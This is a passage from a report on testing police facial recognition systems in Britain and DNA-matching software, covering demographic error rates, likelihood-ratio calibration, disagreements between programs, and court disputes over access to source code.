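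### Live recognition in London and Cardiff

The best public evidence on a system used by police comes from Britain. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned NPL, the national measurement institute, to test NEC's NeoFace software, which both forces used. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, paid for the work. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) mainly covers live recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist.

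There is no record of who is in a street crowd to check facial recognition matches against, so NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for film extras, along with a group of police cadets. They walked past the police cameras during five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every walk, so NPL knew who had passed and when.

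NPL saved the video and replayed it later against its own watchlists. The participants were not on the real watchlist, since false alarms about them would have disrupted the police operation. One of NPL's watchlists held about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. Any match to a participant was an error. Another added the participants' photographs so that NPL could count how often the software recognised them. Each test covered about 4,000 walks.

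At NEC's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised participants on 89 percent of their walks and falsely matched them on 0.3 percent. Police watchlists are much shorter than the one used in this test, so they produce fewer false matches. For a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, Mansfield estimated one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. Between 24,000 and 38,000 people passed each London deployment, which implies about four to six false alerts a day. An earlier version of the software, used with shorter watchlists, had recognised only 72 percent of people and raised a false alert for one in 1,000.

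The 89 percent figure slightly overstates the system's accuracy during the deployments. In Cardiff, extreme heat disabled the cameras, and officers set up a replacement without the usual adjustments. NPL noticed poor results from the replacement and reran that video with looser settings for detecting faces, which brought accuracy back up. The police had only the poorer results that afternoon. NPL then adjusted the London settings too, which raised the overall rate from 85 to 89 percent.

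Field conditions affected accuracy in ways that a test on portraits would not reveal. On the most crowded day, the software recognised 91 percent of people taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 percent of shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them. Most of the cadets came that day, which partly explains why the software recognised 84 percent of participants under 21 but 93 percent of those over 42.

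The rates were 91 percent for Asian, 89 percent for white and 86 percent for Black participants. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83 percent, compared with 90 percent for everyone else. Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable across sex and ethnicity at this threshold because none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap for Black women was just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against a cut-off of 0.05.

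NPL's rule is a weak test of fairness because a smaller study is less able to detect a difference, which makes a biased system more likely to be declared equitable. The study included only 60 Black women, and its data are compatible with anything from no gap to a gap of about 14 percentage points.

At the 0.6 threshold, the software falsely matched seven participants, four Asian and three Black, although white people accounted for 45 percent of the walks. Mansfield found no significant imbalance. By a simple calculation, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black if ethnicity made no difference is about 1.5 percent, though choosing this comparison after seeing the data makes that figure somewhat less reliable. The pattern was clear at the looser threshold of 0.56, where 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were Black. Mansfield recommended that police use 0.6 or higher where they could.

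NPL also tested searches of still photographs, and the software ranked the right person first every time. But staff had retaken blurred pictures, and all of a participant's photographs came from the same day or two. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, by the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, summarized these searches as showing "no demographic performance variation", but that was true only of finding people who were in the database. For people who weren't in it, Mansfield's figures show 17 participants with a wrong match scoring 0.56 or higher, of whom 11 were Black and two were white.

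### The Police National Database

British police also search custody photographs in the Police National Database, using software from a different vendor, Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated this software for the Home Office with the still photographs from 2022. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who weren't.

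With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Large differences between ethnic groups appeared when NPL applied a threshold and measured both missed matches and false matches. The table gives the detection rate and false positive identification rate for each group.

| Threshold | Detected: white | Detected: Asian | Detected: Black | False positives: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black |
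|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 percent for Black women but only 0.4 percent for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people greatly understates the rate for Black women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software missed 17 percent of Black men and 13 percent of Black people overall, compared with 9 percent of white people. No threshold in the table gives every group the same false positive and miss rates, although 0.85 comes fairly close.

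The person at risk from a false positive is usually someone in the database who resembles the person in the search photograph and becomes a suspect. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on candidate lists more than the algorithm does. The algorithm also had a large effect in the laboratory's own example. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, Black women accounted for about 1 percent of searches but 9 percent of the wrong first-place candidates at a threshold of 0.70. The real share would differ because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers of each group.

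NPL used nearly the same photographs in both studies, so the vendors can be compared. With NEC's software, a threshold just above 0.653 would have excluded every wrong match, apart from those between identical twins, and kept about 99.7 percent of the right ones. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software detected 97.4 percent of people but still produced some wrong matches. At 0.90 it produced none, but detected 91.9 percent. The NEC threshold was chosen with hindsight, which favors NEC, but its software was still clearly better at telling the right person from lookalikes on these photographs.

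Mansfield warned the two forces in March 2023 that settings which allowed more false alerts would probably produce them disproportionately among Black and Asian people. That finding concerned NEC's software, but NPL also gave the Metropolitan Police the photographs for testing other products. The report on the database's software is dated October 2025, and the government published it on 5 December with a consultation on police use of face recognition, according to the APCC (2025), the association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces.

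The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", DIGIT reported. The commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

The Home Office replied that police were confident existing training and procedures protected the public. It asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected the inspection to start before the end of March 2026. NPL's study can't support or refute the claim about procedures, because it left out the officers who review the candidates. An inspection could test the claim by giving officers candidate lists that don't contain the right person and counting how often they pick someone.

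The Home Office is also preparing a new national search service with software from Idemia, which NPL tested on the same photographs. The Home Office said the results will inform the service's settings and operator training. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, again with data from 2022. Reusing the data makes products easier to compare, but each test then has the same gaps. All five street deployments took place in bright summer weather, and no participant had aged since their watchlist photograph.

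### Access through the vendor's website or through the police

Testing a system through a public service is quick and cheap, and the tester chooses the photographs, measure and publication date without asking anyone. By contrast, the first British study took about 19 months from the funding award to the report. The Metropolitan Police supplied the server, software licence and custody photographs, and NEC wrote a program so that NPL could run searches in bulk.

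Vendors can still obstruct tests run through a public service by forbidding them in the contract terms or closing a tester's account. AWS said it suspends customers who use its services irresponsibly, and the vendor decides what counts as irresponsible. Legal protection for outside researchers could limit this power, but it would not help when a vendor offers no public service. Buolamwini and Gebru could not test Google in 2017 because it had no public tool for guessing sex, and a member of the public can't open a ShotSpotter account to test whether the system mistakes fireworks for gunshots.

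The tester also sees only what the service returns. Microsoft and Face++ returned a label with no score, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not test whether another threshold would have narrowed the gaps. NPL ran NEC's software itself at several thresholds and saw the scores, so it could find a bias that was mostly hidden at the default setting.

Working with the police allowed NPL to test the right software version in real street conditions, but it also let the police decide whether a test took place. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* calls NPL "independent and impartial". NPL is independent of the vendors, but its clients are police bodies and the ministry responsible for them, which also have an interest in a good result. The unfavourable findings about the Police National Database suggest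 that this interest did not stop NPL from reporting problems.

Even these studies have not measured how well police searches work on the blurred or badly lit images that investigators often have. Mansfield suggested degrading the 2022 photographs in a controlled way and testing again, which would need no new volunteers. Police could also revisit old searches where later evidence, such as DNA, identified the person in the picture, and check where that person had ranked in the results. Solved cases may be easier than unsolved ones, so this would probably overstate accuracy somewhat.

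## Validation studies of DNA-matching software

Vendors and laboratories have run many validation studies of DNA-matching software, using mixtures from known donors. The disputes are about who ran the studies, whether outsiders can see the data, and how to score a likelihood ratio when nobody knows its correct value.

### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a swab from an assault victim's arm holds DNA from two people, and at one tested location the graph has four peaks, for fragment types 11, 13, 15 and 17. The victim has types 11 and 13, so the other person must have 15 and 17, as the suspect does. If type 15 makes up 10 percent of the population's fragments at this location and type 17 makes up 20 percent, a stranger has both with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. (The 2 is there because either type can come from either parent.) These four peaks are certain if the suspect contributed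 and have a 4 percent chance if a stranger did, so

LR = 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25

Laboratories test about 20 locations and multiply the ratios. A ratio of 25 at each of ten locations would come to about 95 trillion.

The ratio of 25 assumes that the victim's DNA is in the sample. Without that assumption, the ratio drops to about 4, because two strangers could have the four types between them in several ways. If the peaks for 15 and 17 are clearly lower than the other two, those types probably belong to the same person, and the ratio rises to 12.5, as long as nothing else indicates who left more DNA.

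Now suppose the peak for 17 is missing. On a strict reading the suspect can't have contributed. But small samples often lose fragments (drop-out), so the program needs a probability, *d*, that any one of the second person's fragments fails to appear. If the suspect contributed, his 15 appeared and his 17 dropped out. A stranger could produce the same graph with two copies of 15, with a 15 and a type hidden under one of the victim's peaks, or with a 15 and some other type that dropped out. If types 11 and 13 each make up 10 percent of the population's fragments,

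LR = *d*(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.01(1 − *d*²) + 0.04(1 − *d*) + 0.14*d*(1 − *d*)]

| Assumed chance of drop-out | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4 |

The same graph is evidence against the suspect's having contributed if the probability of drop-out is 2 percent, but evidence in favour if it is 20 percent. Real programs estimate this probability from the peak heights, since a fragment is more likely to be missing if the peaks near it are low. They also need a probability for stray peaks (drop-in), which could otherwise be mistaken for part of someone's profile.

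The laboratory usually sets the analytical threshold in advance, and the analyst chooses the number of contributors and the two propositions for each case. Butler and colleagues give a textbook example with data from just two DNA locations. The likelihood ratio was 4,143 when the analyst assumed the victim's DNA was present and 2,895 without that assumption. It fell to 8 when the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother.

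Analysts often can't be sure how many people contributed to a DNA sample. Those who only count peaks will mistake about 3 percent of three-person mixtures for two-person mixtures and over 70 percent of four-person mixtures for mixtures of fewer people, according to *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023). The assumed number doesn't always change the likelihood ratio much. In a mixture analysed in *Analysis of Forensic DNA Mixtures with Artefacts* (2013), assuming eight contributors instead of three lowered the ratio from about 126 trillion to 100 trillion.

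### Validation by the maker and by the laboratory

The developer of a program performs developmental validation to show that the method works and on what kinds of sample. Each laboratory then performs internal validation with its own equipment and staff before using the program in cases. In both, testers compare DNA mixtures with the profiles of people who contributed to them and people who did not. Likelihood ratios should be high for contributors and low for non-contributors, and both should move towards 1 as the sample gets poorer.

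A defence expert estimated that the New Jersey State Police spent two to three years on internal validation, with at least five or six analysts. External audits of this work are much less thorough. Under FBI standards, auditors record whether a laboratory has done each required type of study, but Butler and colleagues point out that the audit has no mechanism for judging how well the software performed.

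A laboratory can also validate a program on easier samples than it later analyses. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender argued in its *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) that Bode, a private laboratory, had done this in *State v. Caneiro*. According to the filing, Bode had tested only two mixtures in which the smallest contributor left as little as 25 picograms of DNA (about four cells' worth) and 5 percent of the total, and none with less. The samples Bode analysed in the case were allegedly close to those limits or beyond them.

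### The studies behind TrueAllele and STRmix

TrueAllele and STRmix are the two most used DNA-matching programs, according to *When algorithms testify*. Mark Perlin founded Cybergenetics, the company that sells TrueAllele. In a court statement, *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, he counts over forty validation studies by the company and other groups, eight of them in peer-reviewed journals.

Perlin is an author of seven of the eight studies. Susan Greenspoon, Lisa Schiermeier-Wood and a colleague wrote the other in 2015, a year after Greenspoon and Schiermeier-Wood had published a TrueAllele study with him. Five of the studies used mixtures made in a laboratory, one of them with up to ten unknown contributors. The other three used samples from criminal cases. For example, *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) compared TrueAllele with manual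 methods on 92 samples from 72 cases. Crime samples are realistic, but nobody knows for certain who contributed to them. Studies that use them can therefore show that a program gets more information out of a sample than an analyst does, but not how often the program is wrong. Perlin says that none of the studies needed the source code, which defendants have fought to inspect.

STRmix's supporters cite its wide use. In the Caneiro case, the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025) told the court that 89 laboratory systems were using it in November 2024 and that each had validated it independently. These laboratories are separate from the vendor, but they had chosen the product and wanted to use it. Few have published their results. Butler and colleagues found internal validation summaries for programs of this type from only 16 US laboratories.

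The largest published study pools internal validations from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures and more than 28 million comparisons with non-donors. STRmix's developers wrote it with scientists from those laboratories. John Buckleton, one of the developers, testified that they had run over 9 billion comparisons with non-donors and published more than 100 million. The testing is extensive, but the developers did much of the analysis and decided what to publish.

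### Calls for independent studies and public data

In a September 2016 review of several forensic methods, the U.S. President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) called probabilistic genotyping promising but found published support for it only within limits. For some programs, the evidence covered mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. PCAST expected this range to grow, but wanted studies from groups "not connected with the developers and with no stake in the outcome".

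STRmix's developers presented the 31-laboratory study as their response. It went well beyond PCAST's range, since 2,293 of its mixtures had a contributor below 20 percent. Buckleton wrote to ask whether PCAST would acknowledge this and got no reply. Perlin had given PCAST 34 studies of TrueAllele, seven of them peer-reviewed. A larger study by the developers addresses only the complaint about range, not the one about independence. To the latter, the prosecutor's office replied, "If not them, then who?" It pointed out that outside groups had not been eager to take on so much data, and that a defence expert could not finish assessing the data from one laboratory.

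Outside groups can test these programs. Researchers at Boston and Rutgers universities published almost 25,000 DNA profiles of known origin for such tests, including more than 5,000 mixtures. In 2021, Sarah Riman and two scientists from NIST used these profiles to compare STRmix with EuroForMix, an open-source program. STRmix's developers objected that the team had prepared the data with a third program that removed peaks both programs need. Riman's team had itself acknowledged some faults. The objection seems sound, but it also shows that a vendor who knows the product far better than the testers do can easily dispute an outside test.

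In its June 2021 draft review, NIST went further than PCAST, saying there was not enough public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation, with or without software. Several laboratories replied that accreditation auditors had already seen their studies, and invited NIST to examine them privately. NIST refused because readers would then have to trust NIST instead of the laboratories, and still couldn't check the studies themselves. Two public laboratories instead sent in summaries of their STRmix validations, and STRmix's developers put a large set of results online.

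In the final version (December 2024), Butler and colleagues still found that public validation data lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. They called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, but dropped their original aim of judging its overall reliability. More public data would not have changed this, they said, because no true likelihood ratio exists to check results against. They also rejected the common courtroom argument that a program's good general record makes its result in a particular case reliable. To show that, an expert would need tests on known samples of similar complexity.

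### When two programs disagree

According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, STRmix and EuroForMix usually give likelihood ratios for the same DNA mixture that are within a factor of ten of each other, but the difference can be enormous.

In *New York v. Hillary*, a murder case, STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect having contributed DNA to scrapings from under the victim's fingernails. Perlin wrote in an October 2014 email that TrueAllele had found "no statistical support for a match". At best its results cancelled out to a ratio of about 1, which favours neither side, and most runs pointed towards exclusion. A jury would therefore have heard strong evidence of contact only from STRmix.

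In a later federal drug case, both programs favoured excluding the defendant as a source of DNA from a plastic bag, but they differed on the strength of the evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reported a ratio of 24 from STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million from TrueAllele. He had advised the prosecution, which wanted to keep the DNA evidence out.

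Developers of both programs replied. *Commentary on*, a letter from TrueAllele's side by Perlin, Butt and Wilson, attributed the gap to the input. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix had used only the 24 above the laboratory's threshold of 40 fluorescence units. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, a letter from STRmix's side by Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), gave a similar explanation. Both groups reran STRmix with other settings.

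| Analysis of the plastic bag | Threshold | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele, as reported | None fixed | 1.2–16.7 million |
| STRmix, as reported | 40 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 125,000 |
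| The same, with a third contributor | 25 | 20 |
| The same, with a third contributor | 10 | 4 |

The reruns show that different inputs can explain the gap, but also that one program's result depends heavily on its settings. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 strengthened the result about a million-fold, and adding a third person at a threshold of 10 removed nearly all of it. The last comparison is rough because two different teams did the runs.

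Thompson recommended that analysts repeat such analyses with different thresholds and numbers of contributors, and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues objected that laboratories set the threshold in advance to keep out false peaks, that nothing in this sample suggested a third person, and that reruns encourage analysts to pick the answer they want. That risk is real, but a laboratory could avoid it by choosing the reruns beforehand and reporting them all. A court that hears only the figure "24" can't know that a routine setting produced it.

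EuroForMix and STRmix disagreed about a DNA mixture whose contributors were known. NIST made the mixture for a 2013 exercise, choosing four donors who shared so many fragment types that it looked like three people's DNA. Testers then compared it with an invented person, assembled from the donors' types. In one analysis, an early version of EuroForMix gave a ratio of about 5 million in favour of this person being a contributor. STRmix gave a ratio of less than one billionth, which is very strong support for exclusion.

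Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™*, trace this to how the programs handle unknown quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA. EuroForMix normally finds the values that best explain the peaks under each proposition separately, then compares the two best fits. It estimated three nearly equal shares when it had to include the invented person, but a mixture of about two to one, with almost nothing from a third contributor, when it did not. STRmix averages over many possible values, including those that fit badly, which makes it harder for one well-fitting combination to raise a non-donor's likelihood ratio.

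STRmix's developers declare no financial interest in it, but they are not neutral about a rival program. STRmix did not do well on this mixture either. When testers compared the mixture with 10,000 invented people of the same kind, 41 percent got a likelihood ratio above 1 from STRmix and 99.98 percent did from EuroForMix. Such disagreements have influenced reporting rules. A German expert group found that ratios from four programs differed by a factor of 10,000 on the same samples, and advised laboratories to call any ratio below a million inconclusive.

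### Testing without a true ratio

Kalafut and colleagues compare such disagreements to two weather forecasts that differ. The difference alone doesn't show which forecaster to believe, so one needs their past records. Forecasts are easier to check than likelihood ratios, because it either rains or it doesn't. A likelihood ratio depends on a model and on assumptions about the case, so even a tester who mixed the sample can't say whether the right answer was 1,000 or 10,000. A ratio above 1 for someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture isn't necessarily a mistake either, since that person's profile can fit the mixture by chance.

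What testers can check is calibration, which means whether ratios of a given size are right as often as they should be. In a test with equal numbers of donors and non-donors, donors should outnumber non-donors 1,000 to 1 among the results with a ratio of 1,000. With unequal numbers,

odds that the person is a donor = (donor comparisons ÷ non-donor comparisons) × LR

Buckleton and colleagues analyzed 338 comparisons with donors and 31,912 with non-donors. They took the results from an earlier study that developers of two DNA-matching programs had written together.

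| Likelihood ratio | Donors expected | Donors found: STRmix | Donors found: EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 10–51% | 10% (2 of 20) | 2% (3 of 154) |
| 100–1,000 | 51–91% | 67% (4 of 6) | 16% (5 of 32) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 91–99% | 80% (12 of 15) | 50% (3 of 6) |
| 10,000–100,000 | 99.1–99.9% | 85% (11 of 13) | 64% (16 of 25) |
| 100,000–1 million | 99.91–99.99% | 69% (9 of 13) | 80% (12 of 15) |

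EuroForMix's ratios were too high throughout this range. STRmix's were about right up to 1,000 and too high above that. Buckleton and colleagues caution that few non-donors get high ratios, so the rows for high ratios can't be accurate. But small numbers don't fully explain the bottom row, because in a calibrated program the chance that a non-donor gets a ratio of *k* or more can't exceed 1 in *k*. In 31,912 non-donor comparisons, the expected number of ratios of 100,000 or more is therefore at most 0.3, and STRmix had four. One awkward mixture might account for all four, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

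Testers can also count misleading results. In the same data, 0.3 percent of non-donors got a ratio above 1 from STRmix and 7 percent did from EuroForMix, though most of these ratios were below 10. Neither measure is enough alone, because a program that always returned a ratio of 1 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Testers also need to measure how well a program separates donors from non-donors. All these figures also depend on the samples, and if a study includes many easy mixtures, they can mask poor results on hard ones.

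Very large ratios mostly cannot be tested directly. To check a ratio of a billion, a tester needs more than a billion comparisons with non-donors, or a statistical shortcut that concentrates on the non-donors who fit best. A New Jersey jury heard a STRmix ratio of 57.4 quadrillion, about 2 billion times the number of non-donor comparisons in the 31-laboratory study. That figure depends on the model and on multiplication across DNA locations. Most non-donors in these tests are unrelated to the donors. The public defender argues in the filing that laboratories' own validations show a significant risk of high ratios for donors' relatives, and that neither Bode nor the New Jersey State Police had tested for this.

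## Source-code review in criminal cases

Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, so some defence lawyers have asked for experts to read the source code of the program that calculates it and compare the code with the method the developers published. The first such review of a program from New York City found a function that its developers had not disclosed.

### The hidden function in FST

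New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's crime laboratory, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. Although the laboratory is a public body, it called FST proprietary and for years refused to let defence experts read the code or run the program, even under a protective order that would have penalised them for disclosing confidential material.

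That changed in the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in a Bronx apartment where he was staying, and FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence the code under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed it for the defence. Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, which then published the code.

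Adams found that FST sometimes discarded part of the evidence without telling the user. The program compared DNA at 15 locations. At each one, a function added up how common the observed fragment types were in each of four ethnic groups. If the total reached 97 percent for any group, the program ignored that location. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) also describes this rule.

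If the types found at one location make up exactly 97 percent of the population's fragments, about 94 percent of people (0.97 × 0.97) have only those types, so the location does little to exclude them. The other 6 percent have at least one type that isn't in the mixture, which is evidence that they did not contribute. FST discarded all the data from the location, including that evidence.

The function was a quick repair for a fault in FST's mathematics that could skew results. Laboratory staff discovered the fault soon after they began using FST in April 2011. They took the program offline, changed the code and resumed casework that July. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that they ran a "performance check" on the new version but not another full validation study. They also didn't tell the state commission that had approved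 FST. Eugene Lien, a laboratory official, later said in an affidavit that they had no need to, because the change "did not affect the methodology".

In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues tested this claim by running FST on the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures with the function on and off. The function deleted data from 104 of them, or 24 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Lien's description of the change. Jeanna Matthews also criticised ShotSpotter's testing, and her co-authors on the paper included Adams and two lawyers from public defence organisations.

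The effect on the final result was usually small. In 1,245 comparisons with true contributors, only 36 results moved to a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale, which runs from "limited" to "very strong" support. Three people whom FST had correctly included became wrongly excluded, and one whom it had wrongly excluded became correctly included.

The team also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. It concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, but its counts only partly support this.

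| 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| All false inclusions (ratio above 1) | 23 | 23 |
| False inclusions with at least "moderate" support | 5 | 9 |

The function cleared about as many innocent people as it implicated, so the number of false inclusions stayed the same, though more of them were strong. These numbers are too small to show that FST systematically favoured the prosecution, but they show that an undisclosed change could decide whether the program implicated a particular person. The team found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants.

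The medical examiner's office replied that it stood behind the science, and treated Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. The office had phased out FST at the start of 2017, a change its laboratory chief compared to upgrading a vehicle. A state DNA subcommittee reviewed complaints from defence lawyers and found no "significant malfunctions", according to Schwartz in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, which New Jersey's attorney general filed in a later case.

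Courts have disagreed about FST. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit its results, although Adams had testified that the change made after validation left the program unreliable. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court reversed a murder conviction, holding that scientists did not generally accept either FST or the laboratory's technique for testing very small samples.

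### State v. Pickett

The same dispute arose in New Jersey over TrueAllele, a commercial program. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Conventional analysis linked Corey Pickett to DNA on a ski mask that police found along his escape route, but it could not handle the samples from the guns. TrueAllele's vendor, Cybergenetics, analysed the data and reported finding his DNA on both a revolver and the mask.

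At the time, New Jersey's criminal courts admitted a new scientific method only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. At a hearing on that question, the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, design documents, records of bugs and changes, and the complete data from the validation studies, including any unexpected results.

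Perlin answered that the code was a trade secret. He said that patents covered the program without revealing the code, and that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and could profit from seeing it. He also considered the code unnecessary, because the defence already had more than thirty validation studies and publications. Finally, he argued that the code would take too long to read. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and at ten lines an hour a reader would need 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work.

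Cybergenetics did offer an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

| | Cybergenetics' terms | Defence's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Experts with no interest in a competing product | The same |
| Equipment | An isolated computer, with no way to run the code | An isolated computer, with any software the review needs |
| Records | Handwritten notes only | Notes, excerpts and screenshots |
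| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

The prosecution later dropped some conditions, including one requiring the expert to give the company all notes. It kept the automatic liability, even for negligence, and wanted the defence to carry $3 million in insurance. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had also hired, doubted that any expert would accept the financial risk. He said a rigorous inspection required running the code and consulting specialists in other fields, but the company's terms banned email.

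The trial judge refused to order disclosure in June 2020, and the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed him in February 2021. The appellate court accepted that the code was a trade secret but held that a protective order could keep it from competitors while letting the defence examine it. The court noted that judges in commercial lawsuits often order companies to disclose code. A model order from a federal court in California that handles major patent cases has no automatic financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years also counted against the company, because it suggested that nobody could meaningfully review the code with pen and paper.

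The judges gave little weight to the validation studies because Perlin had helped write almost all the peer-reviewed ones and none had examined whether the code correctly implemented the method. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version in Pickett's case was newer than all of the studies. Eighteen other courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the Appellate Division called these rulings a "house of cards". Many relied on a 2012 decision by a Pennsylvania court, which had cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin was an author of both.

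The ruling was limited to new DNA-matching software at a hearing on reliability, and the defendant still had to show a particular need for the source code. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the vendor's intellectual property, and anything unusual about the case.

Pickett's experts did not get the code immediately. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, but three days later the state's supreme court paused the case while prosecutors sought permission to appeal. *TrueAllele Source Code*, a list of rulings kept by the vendor, Cybergenetics, runs to February 2026 but has no entry for Pickett after that request.

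Most courts have continued to side with the company. Courts ordered access in three of the 24 cases on the company's list, and a higher court reversed one of those orders. New York's highest court also rejected a request for the code, but three judges wrote that whether a protective order could provide access remained an open question, according to the New York Appellate Digest. A Georgia judge refused another request in February 2026.

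### Whether testing finds the errors

In a motion for reconsideration, assistant prosecutor Stephanie Davis Elson argued that the Appellate Division had misunderstood how errors are found, and that testing rather than code review had exposed the problems in both FST and STRmix. She also described both programs as still in use, although New York had stopped using FST four years earlier.

STRmix's developers supported her account of their program. In a statement on the ruling, STRmix (2021) listed how people had found the 14 coding errors then known in released versions.

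| How the error came to light | Errors |
|---|---|
| Users or developers noticed odd results in normal use | 3 |
| One user recalculated intermediate results during its own validation | 3 |
| The developers recalculated intermediate results | 8 |
| An outside expert reviewed the code | 0 |

Outside experts had inspected the code three times by then and missed errors in it. In a declaration supporting a defendant's request for TrueAllele's code in another case, the computer scientists Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) had named STRmix among programs whose flaws "frequently went undiscovered" until experts reviewed the code for a court. The developers' record contradicts that claim. The Appellate Division similarly wrote, mistakenly, that independent analysts had found STRmix's errors by reviewing the code, but acknowledged later in the same opinion that testing had found them first.

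The developers also corrected a statement that the defence had quoted from a ruling in Washington State. The judge had written that Adams found issues in STRmix's code that "negatively affected" how it worked. According to the transcript, Adams had said only that he learned things from the code that were important to understanding the program.

The same record gives less support to the vendors' broader claim that validation is enough. All 14 errors were in released versions, so testing before release had missed them. One error dated from 2012 and was discovered in Queensland, Australia, about three years later. It affected 60 criminal cases, and the laboratory issued new statements in 24. STRmix says that any changes to the likelihood ratios were minor and that the corrections came before the courts heard the cases.

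Such an error can easily go undetected in a validation study. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the Queensland error in 22, or about one in 900. If the error is equally rare in test mixtures, a laboratory that tested 91 of them, the average in STRmix's 31-laboratory study, would have had about a 10 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The laboratory would then have had to notice the error without knowing the correct ratio.

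Heimdahl and Matthews made the related argument to the Appellate Division that correct results on some samples don't guarantee correct results on others. FST, for example, keeps every location in a mixture whose types add up to 96.9 percent but drops an entire location at 97 percent. Even thousands of correct results below that limit wouldn't show how the program handles mixtures at or above it.

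In practice, though, FST's validation mixtures often exceeded the limit. If the laboratory had rerun all 439 mixtures after changing the code and compared the new results with the old ones, it would have seen the effect without knowing any of the true ratios. The original validation study could not have revealed the function because the laboratory added it later.

Schwartz cited an article by STRmix's developers to argue that testing had also revealed FST's function and that the code only confirmed it. Matthews and colleagues instead credit examining the code together with independent testing. Either way, FST is a poor argument for denying access, because the laboratory had refused to release both the working program and the code. People found most of STRmix's errors by recalculating intermediate steps, which an outsider who sees only a final ratio can't do. Cybergenetics says that outsiders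 can test TrueAllele online without buying it. Such testing helps, but it doesn't show them how the code handles unusual data.

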